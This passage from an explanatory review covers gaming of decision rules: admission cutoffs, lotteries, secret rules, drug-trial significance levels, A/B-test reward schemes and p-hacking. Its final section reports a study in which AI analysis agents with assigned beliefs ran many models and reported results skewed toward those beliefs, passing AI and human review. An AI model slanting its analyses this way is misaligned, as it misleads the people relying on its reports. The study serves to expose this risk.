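Over the two years, errors fall from 49.7 to 34.2 and instances of gaming from 52.2 to 39.5. But gaming by qualified applicants more than doubles, and nearly all of it happens in the first year. Qualified applicants in the first year therefore bear the burden of making the second year's decisions more accurate. In a version with ten features, the first year's applicants also faced 38 wrong decisions per 100 instead of 26.

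These gains depend on how the weights affect the costs of gaming, which Alhanouti and colleagues assumed. In their main simulation, giving a feature more weight can make it easier to game the following year. But they also report that test preparation became cheaper when colleges gave test scores less weight, which suggests the opposite relationship. In another version, where more weight makes gaming harder and the cost structure also differs, total errors still fell, from 67.1 to 40.4. Qualified applicants gamed slightly less in that version, so the extra burden on them is not inevitable.

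### Applicants who misjudge costs and chances

Even an institution that knows the costs of manipulation may not know how people will weigh them. In *Beyond Rational Illusion*, Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) replace the perfectly rational applicant with one who has three biases from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people make risky choices. These applicants feel losses, including the effort of gaming, more strongly than gains. They judge their own position roughly, as a student might guess an exam mark to the nearest ten. They also overrate small chances and underrate large ones, so they might treat an 80% chance like a 60% one.

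A rule designed for rational applicants can then fail in two ways. "Over-defence" means rejecting qualified people to stop gaming that never happens. If applicants to the university felt the cost of each point as 2.25 times its actual size, the default in Lv and colleagues' simulations, they would add at most 9 points instead of 20. A cutoff of 70 would then reject qualified applicants with ability between 50 and 61. "Under-defence" means people change their features more than the rational model predicts, so some unqualified people pass the cutoff.

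Lv and colleagues compared a classifier designed for rational applicants with one designed for biased applicants, on five real datasets and one synthetic one. When the simulated applicants were biased, the classifier designed for them was more accurate on every dataset, by 9 to 13 percentage points. When a fifth of applicants were rational and the rest biased, its advantage was 4 to 9 points. When all applicants were rational, the classifier designed for rational applicants was more accurate on three datasets, by up to 3.2 points, and slightly less accurate on the other three.

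The large gains are to be expected, because the simulated applicants had the kinds of bias that the winning classifier was designed for. The experiment shows that a wrong model of behaviour can do a lot of damage, but it provides no evidence that real applicants have these biases. The classifier for biased applicants also relies on a best guess about behaviour, so it can fail in the same way as one that relies on a best guess about costs.

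### Whether worst-case rules are too strict

Worst-case rules may well be stricter than they need to be. In Brückner and colleagues' work on spam filters, the filter designed for a worst-case spammer usually performed worse than filters designed under a milder assumption about the spammer.

A minimax rule over manipulation costs isn't necessarily strict, however. It also accounts for people gaming *less* than expected, which is why the cutoff in the two-feature example is 1.52 and not 2.02. The rule becomes strict if the list of plausible costs includes very low ones but not high ones, or if wrong admissions count for much more than wrong rejections.

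If the institution's best guess is right and S is 1.03, the minimax cutoff of 1.52 misclassifies 3.6% of people, compared with 2.3% for the cutoff based on that guess. If S is 2.02, the figures are 3.6% and 7.8%. The minimax cutoff therefore does better on average only if the chance that S is 2.02 is more than about 24%. An institution that can put reasonable probabilities on the two cases should minimise its average loss instead, unless a single bad result would be intolerable. A spam filter that updates every day also has less need for the minimax rule, because it can soon correct a mistake.

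The objection is stronger from the applicants' point of view. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's rule minimises the institution's worst-case loss, which doesn't include the costs qualified people bear to be accepted. Raising the cutoff from 1.03 to 1.52 protects the institution but increases the social burden, whatever the costs of manipulation turn out to be.

### Declining to decide

An institution that is unsure about a case can decline to decide it, for example by sending it to a human reviewer. Alkarmi, Huang and Liu (2025), in *When In Doubt, Abstain*, study how this option affects gaming. They prove that if the institution keeps the same classifier and abstains optimally, having the option never makes it worse off, because it can choose never to abstain.

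In the main example, people's features are evenly spread from −2 to 2, and those above 0 are qualified. The classifier accepts anyone who appears to be at 0 or above, except that the institution leaves a case undecided if the feature appears to be within a distance T of 0. A mistake costs the institution 1 and an undecided case costs it c. Acceptance is worth 1 to an applicant, and moving a distance d costs them d²/K², so no one will move further than K. Applicants gain nothing from being undecided, so they have to reach T to benefit.

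Suppose K is 1 and c is 0.3. Without abstention, everyone between −1 and 0 moves to 0 and gets in, so a quarter of decisions are wrong. With abstention, the best T is 1, which no unqualified person will try to reach. The institution makes no mistakes and leaves a quarter of people undecided, which reduces its loss from 0.25 to 0.075 per person.

However, qualified people between 0 and 1, who used to be accepted without spending anything, now have to move to 1. They make up half of all qualified people and spend an average of a third of the value of acceptance, the same as the unqualified people between −1 and 0 used to spend. Abstention works like a stricter cutoff here, but an actual stricter cutoff would do better. If the institution rejected everyone below 1, it would make no mistakes and leave nobody undecided. Abstention is useful in this example only because the classifier is fixed.

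Whether abstention deters gaming depends on how far people can move. If K is 2 or less, unqualified people game less with abstention. They stop completely if c is below 0.5, and their average movement falls by at least a quarter if c is higher. If K is above 2, abstention can increase gaming. Suppose K is 3 and c is below 0.5. Without abstention, every unqualified person moves to 0, an average distance of 1. With abstention, the best T is 2. Only half of the unqualified people then game, but they move an average of 2.5, so total movement by unqualified people rises by a quarter.

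A real review process could change these results. If reviewers accepted some of the undecided cases, people would have a reason to manipulate their features to reach the undecided range, a behavior the model rules out. Reviewers also cost money, and applicants have to wait for their decisions.

### Accepting people at random

An institution can instead remove the reason to game by making the chance of acceptance rise gradually with the score, as in the lottery between 40 and 60 described earlier. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, define a rule's efficiency as its accuracy minus what qualified people spend on gaming. They prove that, for a single score and under mild conditions on costs, the most efficient rule gives nobody a reason to game.

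The university example shows why. Under a cutoff of 70, an applicant with ability 60 pays 0.5 for a guaranteed place, which is worth no more to them than a free 50% chance of admission. Suppose the university replaces the cutoff with a chance of admission that rises from 0 at a score of 50 to 1 at 70. As in the earlier lottery, nobody gains by buying points. The university now wrongly rejects 10% of applicants, but qualified applicants save 0.1 when averaged over all applicants, so efficiency stays at 0.9. Moving the lottery down to the range from 40 to 60 halves the errors and raises efficiency to 0.95.

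Every qualified applicant with ability between 50 and 70 is better off under this lottery than under the cutoff of 70. An applicant with ability 51 has a 55% chance of a place at no cost, whereas getting a place under the cutoff would have cost them 0.95. The university makes more wrong decisions under the lottery, so one that cares only about accuracy would keep the cutoff.

That changes when the university doesn't know the cost of a point. Suppose the most applicants can add is somewhere between 20 and 40 points. The minimax cutoff is then 80, which misclassifies up to 10% of applicants. A lottery in which the chance of admission rises between scores of 30 and 70 also misclassifies 10%, but nobody spends anything on gaming. If the most applicants can add is instead somewhere between 0 and 40 points, the minimax cutoff is 70 and can misclassify 20%, while the same lottery still misclassifies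 10%. In this example, the lottery has the better worst case whenever the upper end of the range is more than twice the lower end.

The university has to design the lottery for the lowest plausible cost of manipulation. If it uses the lottery for scores from 40 to 60 and applicants can add 40 points, everyone with ability above 20 will raise their score to at least 60, and the university will wrongly admit 30% of applicants.

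Braverman and Garg describe several obstacles to using the lottery. The law may require identical treatment for people with identical features. As with other commitment rules, the university is also tempted to abandon the lottery once everybody reports honestly, because a cutoff of 50 would then make perfect decisions. Competition strengthens this temptation, as it does for lenders. Universities would also have to coordinate their lotteries, because someone with an independent 50% chance at each of three universities has an 87.5% chance of getting into at least one.

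Braverman and Garg suggest instead making the measure itself noisier, for example by restricting what the institution may see. With a fixed cutoff on a noisy score, a person's chance of acceptance rises gradually with their exact score, and the institution cannot go back on this because it never sees the exact score. In examples they construct, noise makes decisions more accurate overall and equally accurate for two groups with different gaming costs. An institution would still need to know something about those costs to choose the right amount of noise, and some qualified people would be rejected by chance.

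### Keeping the rule secret

An institution that doesn't know people's costs of manipulation can keep its cutoff secret to make it harder to aim at, but people can still try to work it out. In Germany, a crowdsourcing project collected people's data to reverse-engineer the company Schufa's secret credit score. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, study applicants who learn about a secret rule from examples, such as the decisions their friends received. The institution uses a rule designed for people who know it, and hopes it will work at least as well on people who have to guess.

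Ghalme and colleagues define the "price of opacity" as the error rate when the rule is secret minus the error rate when it is public. They find that this difference can be large even when applicants guess the rule well.

Suppose the university keeps its cutoff of 70 secret and applicants believe it is 68. The two cutoffs differ on only 2% of possible scores. But applicants with ability between 50 and 68 buy just enough points to reach 68, and those between 68 and 70 buy none because they think they don't need any. The university wrongly rejects all of them, which is 20% of applicants, and many of them bought points that didn't help. With a public cutoff, it would have made no mistakes. If applicants believe the cutoff is 72, the damage is much smaller. Those with ability between 50 and 52 give up, and some of the others buy more points than they need.

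Ghalme and colleagues use the term "enlargement set" for the people whose result depends on whether the rule is secret, because gaming turns a small disagreement about the rule into a large group of affected people. They prove that secrecy can only hurt these people, since a public rule would have accepted all of them. Secrecy also makes the institution's decisions worse if most people in the group are qualified, which must be true when the group is more than twice as large as the number of people the public rule misclassifies.

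Hiding the cutoff can also reduce errors. Suppose the university uses the naive cutoff of 50 and applicants believe it is 48. Those with ability between 28 and 48 buy points to reach 48, and the university correctly rejects them. Its error rate is zero, compared with 20% if the cutoff were public. Secrecy can therefore prevent errors under a naive cutoff but cause many under a strict one, so an institution that adopts a strict cutoff as a precaution should be wary of also hiding it.

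In experiments with data on loan requests, Ghalme and colleagues found that hiding the decision rule can substantially increase prediction error, an effect they call the price of opacity. They also found that secrecy disproportionately harms people with few social connections, who have fewer examples to learn from. The institution could avoid the added error if it could predict what applicants would believe about the rule, but hiding the rule makes their behaviour harder to predict.

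In the Kenyan experiment, by contrast, even the robust rule was more accurate when it was secret. But that rule changed people's payments gradually, so a participant who guessed slightly wrong did not lose everything by falling just short of a cutoff. Ghalme and colleagues' result is therefore most relevant to pass-or-fail decisions, where a qualified person can lose the whole benefit over a small misunderstanding.

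## Significance tests when applicants choose whether to be tested

So far, the institution has judged everyone, and people have chosen how far to change their features. A company with a new drug, however, chooses whether to apply. It cannot honestly change the results of a clinical trial, but it can pay for a trial of a drug that doesn't work and hope for a lucky result. This is a form of gaming, much like retaking an exam without studying, because the trial result is a proxy for the target, which is whether the drug works.

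Regulators usually judge a trial by a significance test. The test computes a *p-value*, the probability of getting results at least as good as the trial's if the drug is no better than the existing treatment. They approve the drug if the p-value is at or below a fixed level, such as 5%. The *false positive rate*, the probability that a drug with no benefit passes, equals that level. A *false negative* is an effective drug that isn't approved.

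The false positive rate differs from the share of approved drugs that are useless, which statisticians call the *false discovery rate*. Suppose companies have 1,000 possible drugs, of which 100 work, and a drug that works has an 80% chance of passing. If the companies test all of them at the 5% level, the regulator approves 80 drugs that work and 45 that don't, so 36% of the approved drugs are useless. That share depends on which drugs the companies choose to test. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* that a lower standard of evidence encourages companies to run more trials of products that are less likely to work.

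### The cost-to-reward bound

Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, derives the level at which a company that knows its product is useless will not bother to test it. Let α be the false positive rate, c the cost of a trial and b the company's reward if the regulator approves the useless product. The company expects to gain αb − c from a trial, so it pays for one if αb is greater than c. To deter it, the regulator needs

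α < c / b

For a trial that costs $50 million, the bound depends on the reward as follows:

| Reward for approval | Bound on the false positive rate | Expected profit from testing a useless drug at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 10% | −$25 million |
| $1 billion | 5% | 0 |
| $5 billion | 1% | $200 million |

The bound still holds if a company runs many trials and submits the best one, because the company pays for each trial before it sees the result. If each trial loses money on average, the whole series does too.

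The bound gives a reason to use significance tests, which are otherwise hard to justify. A regulator that only wanted to choose the better treatment would approve any drug that did better in the trial, however slightly, which amounts to testing at a 50% level. Tetenov notes in an earlier version of the paper, *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (2014), that loss aversion could justify a 5% level only if the regulator weighted losses from wrong approvals 102 times as heavily as equal losses from wrong rejections. A strict level makes more sense as a deterrent to worthless proposals. Anyone can think up thousands of worthless education reforms, for example, and a regulator that approved half of them would soon receive many more.

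In a 2017 lecture, *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, Tetenov applied the bound to phase III trials, the large final trials before approval. With an average trial cost of $119.2 million and a reward of $802 million, the bound is 14.9%. Drugs in the top tenth by sales earn about 5.5 times as much as the average drug, which lowers their bound to 2.7%. These figures are rough. The $802 million is the average research spending per approved drug, which Tetenov used as the reward because another study found that it roughly equalled average profits.

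### When a stricter test helps

Suppose each of the 1,000 drugs belongs to a company that knows whether the drug works, and a trial still costs $50 million. The table compares several significance levels for two sizes of reward.

| Reward | Level | Useless drugs tested | Useless drugs approved | Effective drugs approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | Just under 10% | 0 | 0 | 89 |
| $500 million | 5% | 0 | 0 | 80 |
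| $500 million | 1% | 0 | 0 | 56 |
| $5 billion | 5% | 900 | 45 | 80 |
| $5 billion | Just under 1% | 0 | 0 | 56 |

With a reward of $5 billion, tightening the significance level from 5% to just under 1% prevents all 45 wrong approvals because companies stop testing useless drugs. If they kept testing the same drugs, it would prevent only 36. Tightening also saves the $45 billion that companies would have spent on testing the useless ones, but 24 effective drugs no longer pass. With a reward of $500 million, the 5% level already deters companies from testing useless drugs, so tightening it loses the same 24 effective drugs and has no benefit.

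A stricter test can also stop companies from testing useful drugs. Suppose a drug's true benefit is only one standard error (the typical size of the random error in the trial's estimate). At the 1% level, it has a 9% chance of passing. With a reward of $500 million, that chance is worth $46 million, so the company won't pay $50 million for the trial. At the 10% level, the drug's chance is 39%, and the trial is well worth running. Tetenov proves that a level below c/b never prevents a harmful approval that c/b would have allowed, and lowers the chance of approval for every useful product.

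A regulator with some idea of how many proposals are good should set a level *above* the bound, according to the same paper. The first bad products submitted as the level rises are only slightly worse than the existing treatment, so approving a few of them does little harm, while every good product gets a better chance of approval. The best level falls towards the bound as the share of bad proposals approaches 100%.

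Instead of changing the significance level, the regulator can change the cost of a trial, c, or the reward for approval, b. Tetenov's example is the US Orphan Drug Act, which in effect lowered the cost of trials and raised the rewards for drugs that treat rare conditions. Both changes encourage companies to test useful drugs, but they also lower the bound. If a subsidy halved the cost of a $50 million trial, the bound for a drug worth $500 million would fall from 10% to 5%, and companies would start to test useless drugs at any significance level between the two.

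### Companies that are unsure about their product

Few companies know for certain that a drug is useless. A company that believes its drug has a 10% chance of working may test it in good faith, and the bound does not prevent this.

The regulator can still infer something from the company's decision to pay for a trial. If a trial costs c and approval is worth b whether or not the drug works, the company runs the trial only if its overall chance of approval is at least c/b. The chance that the drug is useless and passes anyway is at most α. The share of approved drugs that are useless is therefore at most α/(c/b) = αb/c. Bates and colleagues established this limit in *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023).

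Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024), in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, find the exact limit. Let q be the company's own estimate of the probability that its drug is useless, and π the chance that a working drug passes. The company runs the trial if

qαb + (1 − q)πb ≥ c

With a $50 million trial, a $1 billion reward, π of 80% and a level of 1%, this holds for any q up to 94.9%. If q were 94.9% for every company, 19% of approved drugs would be useless, even though the level is a fifth of Tetenov's bound. A level of 0.5% would reduce the share to 9.4%.

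The more harm a wrong approval does, the further below c/b the level should be. Shi and colleagues look for levels at which approvals do at least as much good as harm in the worst case. In this example, the highest such level is 2.6% if a wrong approval does as much harm as a right one does good, and 0.5% if the harm is nine times the good.

Tetenov had concluded that c/b is still a sound significance level when companies are unsure of their products' quality, provided that approving a slightly harmful product does only slight harm and that a company's reward doesn't rise ever more steeply with quality. The second assumption is doubtful for drugs, because a few earn far more than the rest. In Tetenov's example of what can go wrong, approval is worth 0 to the company if the product is harmful, 1 if it has no effect and 10 if it is beneficial, and a trial costs 0.5. A company that is 90% sure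 its product is harmful still expects to gain 0.34 from a trial, because of the 10% chance of a large reward, even though the expected effect on the public is harmful.

### Risk and drug approval in the United States

Shi and colleagues apply their limit to three simplified versions of the approval protocols of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The standard protocol requires p-values below 5% in both of two trials, the "modernized" one requires a p-value below 1% in a single trial, and the "accelerated" one requires a p-value below 5% in at least one of two trials. Because the p-values are two-sided, the chance that a useless drug passes a trial by looking beneficial is half the threshold.

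They assume that testing costs $200 million, an approved useless drug earns $800 million, and the company starts with $5 billion. The table gives the highest possible share of useless drugs among those approved. The first figure is for companies that care only about average profit, and the second is for highly risk-averse ones.

| Protocol | False positive rate | Effective drug earns $1 billion | Effective drug earns $25 billion | Effective drug earns $50 billion |
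|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0625% | 0.25% / 0.23% | 7.2% / 3.5% | 13.5% / 5.1% |
| Modernized | 0.5% | 2% / 1.9% | 38.8% / 22.9% | 56% / 30.6% |
| Accelerated | 5% | 20% / 18.8% | 88.6% / 78.3% | 94% / 84.2% |

All three protocols easily satisfy Tetenov's bound, which is 25% here. A company that was sure its drug was useless would expect to earn at most $40 million from a test that costs $200 million. The accelerated protocol can still approve mostly useless drugs, because a 0.3% chance of having a $50 billion drug is enough to justify the cost of testing.

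These figures are upper bounds, reached only if every applicant is as pessimistic as it can be while still finding a trial worthwhile. Nobody knows how close real companies come to that. Shi and colleagues suggest that the FDA might consider looser significance levels for less lucrative drugs.

Risk aversion lowers the ceilings because a cautious company needs a better chance of success before it will risk the money. A regulator that relies on this can set a looser level. If it wrongly assumes that cautious companies care only about average profit, it may set a level so strict that none of them applies.

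### Choosing the size of the trial

Companies also decide how many patients to enrol. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) add this choice to a model in which each company has private beliefs about how effective its product is, and the regulator wants to avoid both wrong approvals and wrong rejections. They count an effective drug that nobody tests as a wrong rejection.

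Their main result is that the best significance level is never below a critical level, at which a company whose drug is exactly as good as the existing treatment would just break even by applying. This holds however the regulator weighs wrong approvals against wrong rejections. At stricter levels, only companies with better drugs apply, so there are no wrong approvals to prevent, and loosening the test reduces wrong rejections. Above the critical level, reducing one error increases the other.

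A drug that is exactly as good as the existing treatment passes with probability α whatever the size of the trial, so its maker would choose the smallest trial allowed. The critical level is therefore Tetenov's bound again, the cost of that trial (including fixed costs) divided by the revenue from approval.

This suggests requiring larger trials instead of a stricter level. In the example with a $5 billion reward, suppose the regulator keeps the 5% level but requires five times as many patients, and the cost rises fivefold to $250 million. A useless drug would then at best break even on average. An effective drug, which would have a 56% chance of passing the smaller trial at the 1% level, is almost certain to pass the larger one. The drawbacks are that many more patients are needed and that nobody would test a drug worth less than $250 million.

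Hossain and colleagues also show that a regulator who looks only at the drugs companies submit can be misled. When the test becomes easier, companies start submitting drugs that are only slightly better than the existing treatment, and many of these fail. The failure rate among effective drugs in trials can then rise, even though a larger share of all effective drugs is approved.

They calculated critical levels from public figures on the costs and revenues of cancer drugs, heart drugs and vaccines. The usual 5% level is about right for a drug with the median revenue in each category. For a cancer drug that earns about $5 billion, the critical level is between 10% and 20%, so a 5% test may discourage useful drugs with modest revenues.

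The match at 5% supports the model less than it seems to, because the study has no data on how companies respond to different levels. Hossain and colleagues suggest that companies may have adapted their prices and trials to the FDA's rule. Their figure for fixed costs, a median of about $650 million for a cancer drug, includes early research. A company has already spent much of that money when it decides whether to run its final trial, so only the remaining cost can deter it. If that cost is $200 million, as Shi and colleagues assume, the critical level for a $5 billion drug is 4%.

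A level of 10% or 20% would also seem to encourage applicants to submit useless drugs with much larger potential revenues. Hossain and colleagues reply that an ineffective drug would rarely become a blockbuster, because doctors and later monitoring would generally expose it. This is reasonable, and it means that b in the bound should be what a *useless* drug would earn before anyone found out.

### Testing several hypotheses at once

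A company can test one drug on several groups of patients, or several drugs in one trial, and each comparison is another chance to pass by luck. Statisticians often use a stricter significance level for each comparison to account for this. The Bonferroni correction divides the overall level by the number of comparisons, so if the overall level is 5% and there are two tests, each test uses 2.5%.

Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus (2021), in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, ask when such a correction is worthwhile, and find that it depends on what the extra comparisons cost. Suppose a study tests J useless treatments at a total cost of C(J), and the researcher gains b from each one that passes. On average αJ of them pass, so the study is not worth running if αbJ is at most C(J). The highest level that deters it is

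α = C(J) / (bJ)

If the cost is entirely fixed, this level is inversely proportional to J, which is the Bonferroni correction. If each extra treatment costs as much as the first, J cancels out and no correction is needed, because the researcher pays in full for each extra chance of a significant result.

Clinical trials fall between these cases. Using published cost data, Viviano and colleagues calculate the levels below for a regulator that would use 5% for a single test. The second column shows illustrative costs, $36 million fixed plus $14 million for each treatment, that produce the same levels when b is $1 billion. The last column gives the Šidák correction, which is almost identical to Bonferroni.

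| Treatments tested | Cost of the study | Level based on costs | Šidák correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 million | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | $64 million | 3.2% | 2.5% |
| 3 | $78 million | 2.6% | 1.7% |
| Very many | Rises without limit | Approaches 1.4% | Approaches 0 |

The usual correction is therefore stricter than deterrence requires. With a very large number of treatments, it would make any one of them almost impossible to approve, even though the company would still have to pay $14 million to add each one.

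By contrast, the appropriate correction is only slightly milder than the standard one for studies proposed to the Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab (J-PAL), which supports experiments on anti-poverty programmes, because extra treatments add little to the cost of these studies. In proposals submitted between 2009 and 2021, a study with 10% more treatments cost only about 1.5% more.

The same reasoning applies to corrections across separate studies. Two studies need no joint correction if each bears its full cost, but they may need one if the first makes the second cheaper. The significance level should be looser for larger samples, because they cost more. All of this assumes that researchers register their hypotheses in advance, so they can't search the data afterwards for a significant result.

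### The trials that nobody runs

Deterrence justifies a strict significance level only where an applicant could be rewarded for passing with a useless product. Phase II trials are smaller trials that help a company decide whether to go on to phase III. Passing them does not bring approval, and a company that lets a useless drug through mainly wastes its own money on phase III. *The burden of the false negatives in clinical development* reports a simulation of phase II in which raising the chance of detecting an effective drug from 50% to 80% increased productivity by 60.4% on average, while tightening the significance level to 1% brought no meaningful advantage.

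Under the bound, final approval would require stricter tests for the most lucrative drugs and looser ones for drugs with small markets. This rule would be hard to apply, because the regulator would have to predict each drug's earnings and every company would have a reason to forecast low earnings. If all drugs had to meet the same significance level, patients with rare diseases would be the most likely to lose treatments that would have worked.

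A regulator also struggles to learn from experience whether its current significance level is too strict because, as Tetenov observes, it cannot see the proposals it has deterred. It therefore cannot tell from past applications how many useless drugs a looser level would attract, or how many useful ones companies have already abandoned.

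## Rewarding people and AI agents for discoveries

A drug company pays for each trial it runs, which limits how many useless products it will test. The people who run tests inside a company or a university usually don't pay for them, and their bonuses or careers may depend on how many discoveries they make or how large those discoveries look. A discovery here means any result that passes a test, whether or not it is true.

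### Paying product teams for measured impact

In an A/B test, a company shows a new feature to randomly chosen users and compares them with users who don't see it. *Rewarding Noise* (Kessler, 2026) studies firms where product teams choose what to test, but the owner of the web page or service decides how to score the results and which features to launch. Nobody can observe a feature's true impact, so the firm rewards teams for the measured impact of their launched features.

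A feature's measured impact is its true impact plus sampling error. A team can't control whether the error is positive or negative, but it can make errors larger by testing more features at once, which leaves fewer users for each. Larger errors benefit the team because it gets credit for features that do well by luck and loses nothing on those that do badly, since they never launch.

Suppose that the true effects of a team's ideas are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, that the errors have standard deviation τ, and that the firm launches every feature with a positive result. Kessler's formulas then give, for N tests,

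average reward = 0.4Nv and average true gain = 0.4Nσ²/v, where v = √(σ² + τ²)

The 0.4 is the height of the standard normal curve at its centre, rounded from 0.399. Let σ be 1, and suppose the team has enough users to test one idea with an error of 1. If it splits those users between four ideas, each test has an error of 2. In the last row of the table, the team instead puts the work of preparing four ordinary features into one ambitious idea, with σ equal to 3.

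| Choice | Reward for measured impact | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary idea, error 1 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Four ordinary ideas, error 2 each | 3.57 | 0.71 |
| One ambitious idea, error 1 | 1.26 | 1.14 |

Splitting the sample multiplies the true gain by 2.5 but the reward by 6.3. The firm would gain most from the ambitious idea, but the team earns nearly three times as much from the four ordinary ones. The team therefore chooses those, and the firm loses more than a third of the possible gain.

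Kessler proves that whenever a team makes the choice that is best for itself under this reward, the firm would gain if the team ran slightly fewer, more precise tests of slightly more ambitious ideas. As the resources needed for each test fall towards zero, the team puts almost everything it has into running more tests and almost nothing into making its ideas more ambitious. Kessler warns that automation and AI could push teams in this direction.

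A firm can benefit from running many small tests. In *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024) study a firm with a single decision-maker who cares about true gains. Using data from Netflix, they find that if tests and launches cost nothing, such a firm should test many more ideas, give each one fewer users and accept weaker evidence than the usual 5% level. In the example, too, four ordinary tests produce a larger true gain than one. With 100 tests, each with an error of 10, the true gain would be 4.0, but the reward would be about 400. A team paid on measured impact would therefore keep splitting its sample long after the firm had better uses for the team's time.

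### Scoring by posterior mean

Kessler's remedy is to pay teams for the *posterior mean*, the firm's best estimate of the true effect after combining the test result with its prior expectation. The basic model uses the same correction for noisy test scores. The firm starts from μ, the average effect it expects from such ideas, and adds only a share k = σ²/(σ² + τ²) of the difference between the measured effect and μ.

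Here the correction also changes what people choose to test. In the example, k is 1/2 for the single ordinary idea, 1/5 for each of the four ordinary ideas, and 9/10 for the ambitious one. The average rewards then equal the true gains of 0.28, 0.71 and 1.14, so the team now prefers the ambitious idea.

That result requires the right values of μ and σ, and a team that can influence them can game the score. If the team persuades the firm that its four ordinary ideas are ambitious, the firm uses σ = 3, which raises k from 1/5 to 9/13 and the reward to 2.47, over twice what a genuinely ambitious idea would earn. Inflating the expected average, μ, raises scores most when tests are imprecise, because those scores depend more on the prior. Setting μ too high by 0.5 adds 0.4 to the score of each idea tested with an error of 2, but only 0.25 to one tested with an error of 1.

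A firm could estimate the prior from many teams' past tests, so that no single team could change it much. But the firm would then shrink the results of unusually good teams too much and those of unusually weak teams too little.

Shrinkage can also fail without any manipulation. If a few features have enormous true effects, the distribution has fatter tails than the normal curve, and a formula that assumes normality may discount a real breakthrough as luck. Each launch also makes the service more complicated to maintain, a cost the team doesn't bear. In the example, half of the tested features launch, so four tests lead to two launches on average and one test leads to half a launch. If each launch costs the firm more than 0.29, the firm does better testing one ordinary idea than testing four, but a reward based on the posterior mean still pays the team more for four. The firm would have to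 deduct the cost of each launch from the reward.

### What changed at Amazon

Amazon had long calculated posterior means for its A/B tests, but it assumed such an implausibly large variance of true effects that the means were almost identical to the raw results. In 2024 it corrected this assumption, and the owner of one heavily used part of its site began using the new estimates to score tests and approve launches. Kessler compares the tests teams ran there between September 2023 and January 2024 with those from the same months a year later.

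The number of tests fell by about 15%, and the typical error fell by more than 30%. The spread of true effects grew by about 60% on one of the two main metrics and roughly doubled on the other, though the second estimate is imprecise. On both metrics, the spread more than doubled relative to the error. Launches fell by more than half, but Kessler estimates that the value of testing rose by about 60%.

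Teams did what the theory predicts, but the new scores may not be the only reason. The owner changed the launch criteria at the same time, and stricter criteria alone could discourage weak tests. A company-wide trend is a less likely explanation, because in another part of Amazon's site that kept the old scoring, the number of tests rose and precision hardly changed. The 60% figure comes from the model, with launch costs set to zero, and isn't a measured rise in sales or use.

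### Paying for a second measurement

A firm does not need a prior if it measures each feature twice. In the Meta paper *Incentive Alignment in Online Experimentation*, Soumalias, Mudd and Zaidi (2026) propose *sample splitting*. The firm uses results from one group of users to decide whether to launch a feature, and results from a separate group to set the team's reward. Luck in the first group does not carry over to the second, so the average reward equals the average true gain.

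Suppose the firm in the four-idea example sets aside a fifth of the users for the second measurement. The launch decisions become slightly less accurate, and the true gain falls from 0.71 to 0.65. Soumalias and colleagues prove that, at the usual significance levels, setting aside a fifth of the users loses at most a fifth of the achievable value.

They also show that no significance level can solve the problem alone. In their proof, one idea has a large true effect, and many others have no effect but highly variable results. Whatever level the firm sets, a team paid for measured impact can earn more by spreading its users across the worthless ideas, and the firm then gains nothing.

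Their simulations had 1,600 ideas, most of them slightly harmful and a few very valuable. When teams knew the true effects, paying for measured impact lost 7.4% of the achievable value and sample splitting lost 1.0%. When teams had only a rough idea of the effects, the losses were 42.1% and 11.6%.

Another proposal keeps all the users in one sample and charges the team a fee for each test. The fee equals what the team would earn on average, through luck, from a feature with no effect. At the 5% significance level, the fee for a test with a standard error of 2 is 0.12. Harmful ideas then lose the team money on average. But the fee only partly aligns the team's incentives with the firm's, and the guarantee is much weaker, at about 18% of the achievable value.

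### P-hacking

Researchers can also find a lucky result without collecting any new data. *P-hacking* means trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result, then reporting that one. A researcher might drop some participants, measure the outcome differently or adjust for another variable. If 20 independent analyses each had a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be 64%. Analyses of the same data tend to agree, so the actual chance is lower but still well above 5%.

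Brian Wansink, who directed the Food and Brand Lab at Cornell University, published popular findings about eating habits. Investigators found that the lab had repeatedly split and reanalysed its data until significant effects appeared, and journals retracted 18 of its papers.

The cost-to-reward bound for drug trials offers little protection here because it relies on each attempt being expensive. AI agents that write and run their own analysis code have made attempts very cheap. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), an agent tried 100 analyses in about 15 minutes for $1.68.

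### AI analysts with opposite beliefs

Miao and colleagues gave agents a dataset and one of four disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state or whether coffee affects health. They assigned each agent a belief in a short paragraph, with 20 agents on each side of each question. They told every agent to "analyze it rigorously using your best statistical judgment" and told none to look for a particular result. Each agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, and then chose one of the 100 to report.

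The agents' reports followed their beliefs on all four questions. On immigration, the agents estimated how much support for welfare changes with each extra percentage point of immigrants, and the estimates of agents with opposite beliefs differed by 2.0 percentage points. Human research teams with opposite views had differed by 2.8 points on the same data, so the agents' gap was 72% as large. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any real relationship, the agents' estimates still differed by 0.8 points.

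The agents' records show that those with opposite beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round but reacted differently. For example, two agents found the same negative association between immigration and support for welfare. One treated it as evidence for its belief, while the other attributed it to differences between countries and added more adjustments. The gap between agents with opposite beliefs widened over the ten rounds, and again when they chose which model to report.

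Reading the final reports would not have exposed the problem. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 reports (86%), and the figures above come only from those. At least two of three human experts passed 31 of a sample of 40 (78%). The experts often disagreed, so a pass is weak evidence that an analysis was good, but reports on both sides passed at similar rates.

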